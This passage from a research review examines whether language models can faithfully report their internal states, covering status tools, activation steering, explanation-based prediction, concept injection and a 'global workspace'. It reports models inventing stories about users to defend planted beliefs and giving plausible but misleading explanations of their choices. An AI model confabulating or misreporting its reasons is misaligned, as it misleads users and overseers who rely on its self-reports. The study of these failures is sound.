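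The models chose when to use the reset tool and were advised in its description to use it under strain, so they may have used it when their ratings were at a peak and about to fall anyway. Comparing whole sessions avoids this problem. Between the early and late parts of a session, Grok's average rating rose by 1.26 points with the reset tool and by 2.78 points with the status tool. Claude's rose by 0.65 points with the reset tool and by 1.60 with the status tool, while Gemini's rise differed little between the two.

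Szeider argues that a faithful report should not change when only the wording around the task changes. But the models were rating their own state, not their progress, and the wording is part of what they process, so it could affect that state. Szeider acknowledges this and compares the tool to a placebo. A sugar pill can reduce pain, and a patient who then reports less pain is telling the truth. On this reading, the ratings could be faithful to the models' state but a poor guide to their progress.

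One version of the experiment is harder to reconcile with the placebo reading. Szeider told the models to rate only whether their submissions were succeeding, and to treat any language about strain as cosmetic. No submission succeeded, yet the ratings of Gemini and Grok fell after they used the reset tool. Even if the tool had changed the models' state, it had not changed whether their submissions were succeeding. Under this instruction, Claude never used the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

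### Defending a request that nobody made

In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) altered the activations of six open models so that they treated a different topic as the requested one. For example, a model asked for a haiku about a cellphone might reason about quarks and then write a haiku about a quark. When the models had to repeat the request word for word, they named the planted topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. In the four models whose poems were easiest to score, 99 percent of the poems were about the planted topic.

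Warnings hardly helped, and even when the prompt stated the true topic a second time, fewer than 5 percent of the poems were about that topic alone. R1-Qwen-7B's responses often explained the conflict with an invented story about the user, such as that the user had asked for one topic and then corrected themselves. Such stories appeared in 8 percent of its responses to a vague warning and 46 percent of its responses to a warning that named the true topic. Its remaining responses kept to the planted topic.

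Ou compares this to choice blindness, in which people explain why they chose a photograph they had rejected. The comparison fits the stories better than the misquoted requests. A model that reports a request about quarks may be accurately reporting a representation that Ou had altered, much as Szeider's models may have reported a state that the tool's description changed. The user's supposed correction has no similar basis, because the prompt contained no correction and Ou had planted only a topic.

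The six models are fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Larger ones might detect the tampering, since *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that some models can detect planted concepts. Ou also suggests that a planted concept is easier to detect when the model still has an intact representation of the request to compare it with.

### Explanations that improve predictions

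Mayne and colleagues tested how much an observer can learn from a model's explanation. They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, most of them about patients, employees or bank customers. The cases in each pair usually differed in only one or two details. Each of 18 models answered the first case and explained its answer. Five other systems then predicted how the model would answer the second case, once with the explanation and once without it.

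The measure is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33 percent. A gain of 100 percent would mean that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative gain would mean that they lowered accuracy.

All 18 models had a positive gain, ranging from 11 to 36.5 percent, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The gain varied much more between subjects than between models, from 6 percent for moral dilemmas to 42.8 percent for diabetes. Random variation in the models' answers limited the possible gain, but the limit was fairly high. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached a gain of 77.8 percent, compared with the actual gain of 35.6 percent.

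Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so anyone who relied on its plausible explanation would have predicted the wrong choice. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

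The broader results offer little support for the idea that models conceal social bias, even though this example might suggest it. When the models judged people's incomes, their explanations were misleading more often when the second case changed the person's education or occupation. Changes in sex, race or age made almost no difference. The models seem mainly to have had trouble explaining how they used the details most relevant to the task.

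An explanation could also improve predictions without containing information available only to the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 models and by 1.7 to 3 points for the other four families. In every family, the replacement explanations still produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain.

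Nisbett and Wilson reached their conclusion from a similar pattern, in which observers named the same causes as the people they were asked about. Mayne and colleagues emphasise the small but consistent difference that remains, and take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The difference might also come from indirect clues. If a model hedges its explanation, for instance, a predictor can infer that the decision was close and that a small change might reverse it.

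### One property or two

These results are compatible because the studies measure different properties. A hint test checks whether an explanation mentions one known influence, whereas Mayne and colleagues measure how useful explanations are on average. A model could omit every planted hint from its explanations and still have a high gain on patients' records, which contain no hints.

An unfaithful explanation can still lead to correct predictions. Someone who believes that Claude carries the one will predict its answers to sums correctly, even without an explanation from Claude. The gain would then be 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. *From Plausible to Actionable* discusses an assumption, taken from Jacovi and Goldberg, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The two methods of addition are a counterexample, since they differ in every step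 that produces the tens digit but almost always give the same sum. Ou's altered models are another counterexample. A model that claims to have received a request about quarks will usually write about quarks, so readers can predict the poem's topic from the claim even though nobody made the request.

A faithful explanation can also leave out details that readers need to predict the model's answers in other cases. For example, an explanation may correctly identify a patient's age as the deciding factor in a diagnosis but omit the age at which the diagnosis would change.

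Even so, prediction can provide evidence of faithfulness if the cases are well chosen. If an explanation names the wrong factor, predictions based on it will eventually fail on cases that change the real factor and leave the stated one alone. Many of the pairs used by Mayne and colleagues do this because they differ in so few details. The outsiders' success is the main reason for caution. Two models that know the same medical facts will tend to give similar reasons for a diagnosis, and those reasons will often predict the answer even if neither model is describing its own computation.

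How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. If a model's explanations help predict its behavior, a hospital can use them to anticipate how the model will judge similar patients, and can measure how far to rely on them. Explanations that are predictive on average are much less useful to an auditor looking for an influence that the model does not mention, as Mayne and colleagues acknowledge. The models they tested had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons.

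To test whether a model's explanation of an analogy is faithful, researchers would have to intervene inside the model. Suppose a model explains that it matched the sun with the nucleus because both are at the centre. A researcher could alter only the model's representation of which body is at the centre, as McCoy and colleagues moved "clever" from one noun to another, and see whether the match changes. If it does not, the model probably made the match for another reason, such as having read the comparison in a textbook.

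## Whether models can report their internal states

A model can describe itself correctly without drawing on its internal states. A chatbot may correctly say that it is a transformer, but it learned this in training and would say so whatever its activations were at that moment. A model that has mentioned the sea in every sentence may say that it seems preoccupied with the sea, but anyone who read those sentences could infer the same. Even if a model correctly explains that it matched the sun with the nucleus because both are at the centre, it may only be repeating how people explain that analogy.

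In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic counts a report as introspection only if it meets four conditions:

1. The report is accurate.
2. It depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.
3. This influence stays inside the model and does not pass through text the model has already written.
4. The model represents the fact that it is in this state before it puts the state into words.

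The fourth condition is the hardest to test. Suppose researchers stimulate neurons that make a model say "love" and then ask the model what it is thinking about. It begins with "I am thinking about", as it would in almost any answer, and adds "love" because the stimulation has made that word likely. The answer is accurate and has the right cause, but the model need not have registered anything about itself. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models meet this condition.

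### Better than an outsider

Another test is whether a model can predict or describe itself better than a second model that has learned from the same data. If it can, it has privileged access to itself. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) report in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that when Felix Binder and colleagues trained a second model on a first model's recorded behaviour, the first still predicted itself more accurately.

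A model may have such an advantage without observing its own states. If someone asks a model whether it would answer a riddle with "shadow", it can solve the riddle and report the result, and a near copy of the model could do the same. When Siyuan Song and colleagues tested models on judgements about language, they found that most of the models' advantage in describing themselves came from similarity between models, as Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) recount in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. A fair test therefore has to compare the model with an outsider that closely resembles it. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for a model's own explanations over those from another model family, but a more similar model might have done as well.

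### Planting a concept

Lindsey tested introspection by creating the state the model had to report. To make a vector for "dust", he recorded the model's activation just before it replied to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activation for other words. He then added this vector to the model's activations at one layer, a method he calls concept injection. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection began just before this question and continued throughout the answer.

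Lindsey counted an answer as a success if it was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed to detect a thought before naming it. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time when he injected the vector at the best strength and in the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. When he injected nothing, none of the ordinary Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. Injecting vectors also did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answers with no.

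Opus 4 did about as well as Opus 4.1, but among the other Claude models, success did not closely follow general ability. Versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests sometimes claimed to detect thoughts that were not there. Models trained only to predict text made many such claims, and none succeeded more often than it raised a false alarm. Later training therefore has a large effect on what models report, though Lindsey could not tell how much of the difference between models came from that training.

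In one failed trial, the injected concept was "ocean", and the model denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm. In another, it denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and only then reported a thought about amphitheatres. That report fails the third condition, because the model could have inferred the concept from its own text. When the injection was too strong, the concept dominated the answer, and the model might describe a speck of dust as if it could see one.

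In another experiment, Lindsey wrote the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called it an accident. If he also added a "bread" vector to the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. This claim was false, since Lindsey had written the word, but it depended on an earlier internal state that did not appear in the text. People who defend a choice they never made may have no such basis for their explanations.

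### Mostly apples

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models can detect that a concept has been injected without identifying which one. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. The table gives the rates at each model's best layer, excluding incoherent answers.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to detect an injected thought | 53.9% | 31.7% |
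| Named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Claimed a thought when there was none | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

On their account, a model detects that something is unusual but has no access to what it is. The injection continues while the model answers, and the model names the right concept only when the injection causes it to produce that word, as in the example of "love". Otherwise it gives a common, concrete and pleasant word.

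Three other results support this account. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its answers and its right ones after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer, as if the injection took time to overcome the default. When the researchers replaced the model's earlier "Ok" with the concept's name, such as "Bread", naming improved by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, it claimed to detect a thought about as often as before but mentioned the concept much less often, at least for injections in the middle and later layers.

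Stopping injections in earlier layers made no significant difference to how often the concept came up. In these cases, the model did not need continued injection to produce the word, although the effects of the injection could have persisted in the stored activations that its attention heads read.

The wrong guesses of "apple" are weaker evidence than they seem. A model that could identify some injected concepts perfectly and others not at all would still have to guess at the others, and those guesses would be unrelated to the injected concept. The grading model was also instructed to be extremely lenient, so it may have accepted close guesses as correct and marked mainly unrelated ones wrong.

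Even the evidence for detection depends on the layer. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. At layers where the two rates differed, an injection still made Qwen claim to feel as though it had hands 29 percent of the time, and agree that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16.3 percent of the time. Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that some of the detection is real, because Qwen said yes more often when asked about its own thoughts.

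Evidence also suggests that models retain the content of injected concepts. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally denied the injection, but the logit lens showed signs of detection that faded in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while its false alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

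Identification was measured by how much information the recovered concept gave about which of nine concepts had been injected. The document raised this from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. If all nine concepts were equally common, perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, so the model recovered roughly a third of the maximum with the document.

Lederman and Mahowald respond that this experiment does not distinguish recognising a concept from merely being more likely to say its name. A better test would ask a question whose answer is a different word, such as whether the injected thought is about a living thing. Injecting "spider" makes the model more likely to say "spider", but the model would have to use the concept to answer "yes". The researchers could check for a bias towards "yes" by reversing the question so that the correct answer is "no".

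### Information that does not reach the answer

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no ability to report internal states in eight smaller open models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. He altered a model's activations by setting some to zero, rescaling them, adding noise or replacing them, then asked the model whether its computation had changed. In sham runs he asked the same question but altered nothing.

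The study's main score is the probability that the model's report indicates a change more strongly in an altered run than in a sham run, with ties counting as half. A model that always gives the same answer therefore scores 0.5, however often that answer is right. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the score was 0.5007.

The activations did contain the missing information. In the two models that Ferrara tested most thoroughly, a linear probe distinguished altered runs from sham runs with 95.8 and 75 percent accuracy. After further training on this kind of report, one model correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs in a test with new directions. Without that training, the same model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence was lower in altered runs and scored 0.647.

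These results are compatible with Lindsey's, because they come from much smaller models and most of the alterations do not correspond to a concept. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 seldom detected random vectors. Even when he made them much stronger than the concept vectors, the model reported a thought in only 9 of 100 trials.

Ferrara's probes and the signals that fade in Qwen's last layers both suggest that models sometimes fail to report information they contain. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that nothing happened inside it, as it is when people deny that something influenced them.

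### Training models to describe themselves

If a model has information about its internal states, training may teach it to report that information. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used such training to test privileged access. They trained several models to describe the texts that activate each of a set of sparse autoencoder features from Llama 3.1 8B. Each model received the feature's vector in place of a token in its prompt and learned from descriptions that an automated method had produced.

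The table gives scores on two tests, each with a perfect score of 100. In the first, another model judged how closely the descriptions of new features matched the reference descriptions. The second used whole activations, which the explainers had not seen in training, and measured how well each description predicted where that direction would be active.

| Model that gave the description | New features | Whole activations |
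|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, vectors translated at random to begin with | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, vectors aligned beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Llama 3.1 8B's features are described better by Llama 3.1 8B itself than by Qwen or by a model from its own family with almost nine times as many parameters. But its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, describes them just as well, so the advantage comes from having a similar latent space rather than from being the same model. Aligning the larger model's vectors with the smaller one's beforehand also removes much of the larger model's disadvantage. Cheng and colleagues needed a similar alignment before one model could use another's activation for "France".

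The setup also differs from introspection because the explaining model receives a vector as input and learns to translate it into words, whereas a model that introspects has to find the relevant state during its own computation. Li and colleagues also trained models on tasks closer to explaining a decision, such as predicting the effects of activation patching and of removing part of the input, and report the same kind of advantage there.

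Training a model to explain its answers creates a further problem because the training can also change how it answers. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, but switches to A if the prompt contains "Hint: A". A researcher trains it to explain that the hint changed its answer from B to A. If the training also makes the model ignore hints, that explanation is now false.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that a model's explanations can change along with its behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour and penalised it for departing from that behaviour on ordinary questions. Its behaviour still changed a little. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model gave the one that fitted its new behaviour 79 percent of the time for hints, 82 percent for moral judgements of Reddit posts,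 and 63 percent for refusals. Without the penalty, its behaviour changed more, and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new.

The trained model could still predict its own behaviour by working out what it would answer without the hint, as it could with the riddle. Its explanations would then help people anticipate its behaviour, but the model would not need to observe an internal state to produce them. Guo and colleagues therefore do not claim that their models have metacognitive awareness.

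### One computation for deciding and reporting

A report is easier to trust if it comes from the same computation as the decision. In 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues designed a task in which a model learns preferences that nobody states. They trained models to choose on behalf of characters with randomly generated preferences, so common sense could not supply the answers. The value of an option is

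U = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + ... + p₅x₅

where each x is one of its attributes, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and each p is the weight the character gives that attribute.

Suppose Gregor Samsa gives noise a weight of −100 and price a weight of −50 when he buys a washing machine, and the options are otherwise equal. A machine with 0.2 for noise and 0.8 for price has a value of −20 − 40 = −60. One with 0.6 and 0.1 has a value of −60 − 5 = −65, so the model should choose the first, which is quieter. After many such choices, researchers ask the model in a separate conversation what weights it uses. They compare its answer with the weights its choices imply, as psychologists have done with people.

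Atkinson and colleagues followed a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model through this training. At an early checkpoint, the weights implied by the model's choices already correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but the weights it reported correlated with those implied by its choices at only 0.25. At a later checkpoint, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to report its preferences accurately even though the training contained only choices.

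The researchers suspect that reports improve when the preferences move to earlier layers, where the parts of the model that produce reports can use them. Removing the trained changes layer by layer showed that the model that reported accurately stored its preferences earlier. A smaller model with 40 layers also gave much more accurate reports when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained later layers as well.

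To see whether deciding and reporting use the same computation, the team added a new character to each version of the model. They estimated how much each part of the added weights contributed to the choices and to the reports, then computed the cosine between the two lists of estimates. Across 32 pairs of models, the cosine averaged 0.34 for models that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that did not. The team could calculate it without knowing the content of the reports.

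The cosine cannot yet be used to confirm that an individual model's reports are accurate, because the values for accurate and inaccurate models overlap. A low value is also poor evidence that a report is wrong, since a model might produce accurate reports in some other way. In the main comparison, every accurate model was built on the later checkpoint and every inaccurate one on the earlier checkpoint, so the difference between the groups may partly reflect the amount of training.

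Experiments by Guo and colleagues, who copied activations between prompts and measured how much each swap changed the model's answer and its explanation, support the same conclusion. The two effects correlated at 0.89 in the model whose explanations followed its current behaviour, and at about 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. Some correlation is expected because the request for an explanation includes the original question, but this is true of both models.

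### Representations a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the internal states that are available for a model to report. Their *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) borrows from a theory of the brain in which a small amount of information becomes available to many processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the idea by contrasting a mental image, which a person can describe, with the adjustments of posture that a person makes without noticing.

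The method starts from the Jacobian, which Hernandez and colleagues used to find a linear map for a single relation. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in an activation h at position t would affect the final activation at that position and later ones:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

J is an average over more than a thousand texts, so it reflects what an activation tends to make the model say in many contexts. Combining J with the model's last step gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to say "spider", either immediately or later. The J-space is the set of all sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights.

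The J-space is a small part of the latent space but has a large effect on what a model reports. In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each concept's vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, then swapped one part or the other to replace the chosen item with a different one. The J-space part held only 6 to 7 percent of a vector's variance, but swapping it brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers 59 percent of the time. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so 5 percent of the time.

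The researchers chose these directions for their effect on the model's output, so some effect on its reports was inevitable. More surprisingly, the directions also affect reasoning that uses concepts that never appear in the output. Completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the concept of a spider. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" in the J-space, the answer changed from 8 to 6. In Sonnet 4.5, swaps like this produced the expected answer on 70 percent of 50 questions. Replacing "France" with "China" likewise changed the answers about the capital, language and continent, but across a wider set of such questions the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength.

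Some computations bypass the J-space. Researchers asked a model about a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, only at the words of the question. The model then said that the passage was in French and, when naming a famous author in the language, gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In a similar test, the model broke lines of text at the right width without any numbers in its J-space. Numbers appeared there only when it had to report or use the length.

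This may explain some failures of self-report. The noise and rescaling in Ferrara's experiments probably changed little that corresponds to a word, so the models may have had nothing they could readily say about the changes. The rough estimate that Claude 3.5 Haiku makes when it adds 36 and 59 could also lie outside the J-space, which would explain why the model describes the method taught in school instead. Nobody has shown that either explanation is correct, and the authors think their method captures only part of what models can report, partly because its directions represent single tokens.

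### Do analogies use reportable relations?

Completing analogies requires the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, Sonnet 4.5 scored well below Haiku 4.5, a smaller, unmodified model, on analogies. They spared the words that Sonnet 4.5 was about to say, so it did not fail merely because it could no longer say the answer. The removal had almost no effect on its ability to pick the odd one out, which also requires comparing concepts.

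The score does not show what the model lost. To complete "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", the model may need the relation "author of", but it also has to recognise that *1984* is a novel and not a year. None of the experiments described here tested whether the relation itself lies inside the J-space. Relations with a one-word name, such as "author" or "opposite", seem most likely to be there. "The body that the others revolve around" has no one-word name, although the paper describes extensions of the method to phrases.

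A model might also use a relation without having its name in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. The model supplied one, but "adjective" appeared in its J-space only when they asked it to name the part of speech. Analogies could work the same way, with "author" entering the J-space only when someone asks for an explanation. The explanation would then be correct, but the representation behind it would have played no part in the original answer.

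Researchers could test this by swapping "author" for "protagonist" in the J-space while the model completes the analogy. If the answer changes from George Orwell to Winston Smith, the model was using a form of the relation that it can report. They could also split the concept vectors that Opiełka and colleagues found for relations such as "antonym" into the parts inside and outside the J-space, and see which part steers the model's answers. If it is mostly the outside part, models may complete analogies correctly with relations that they cannot readily describe.
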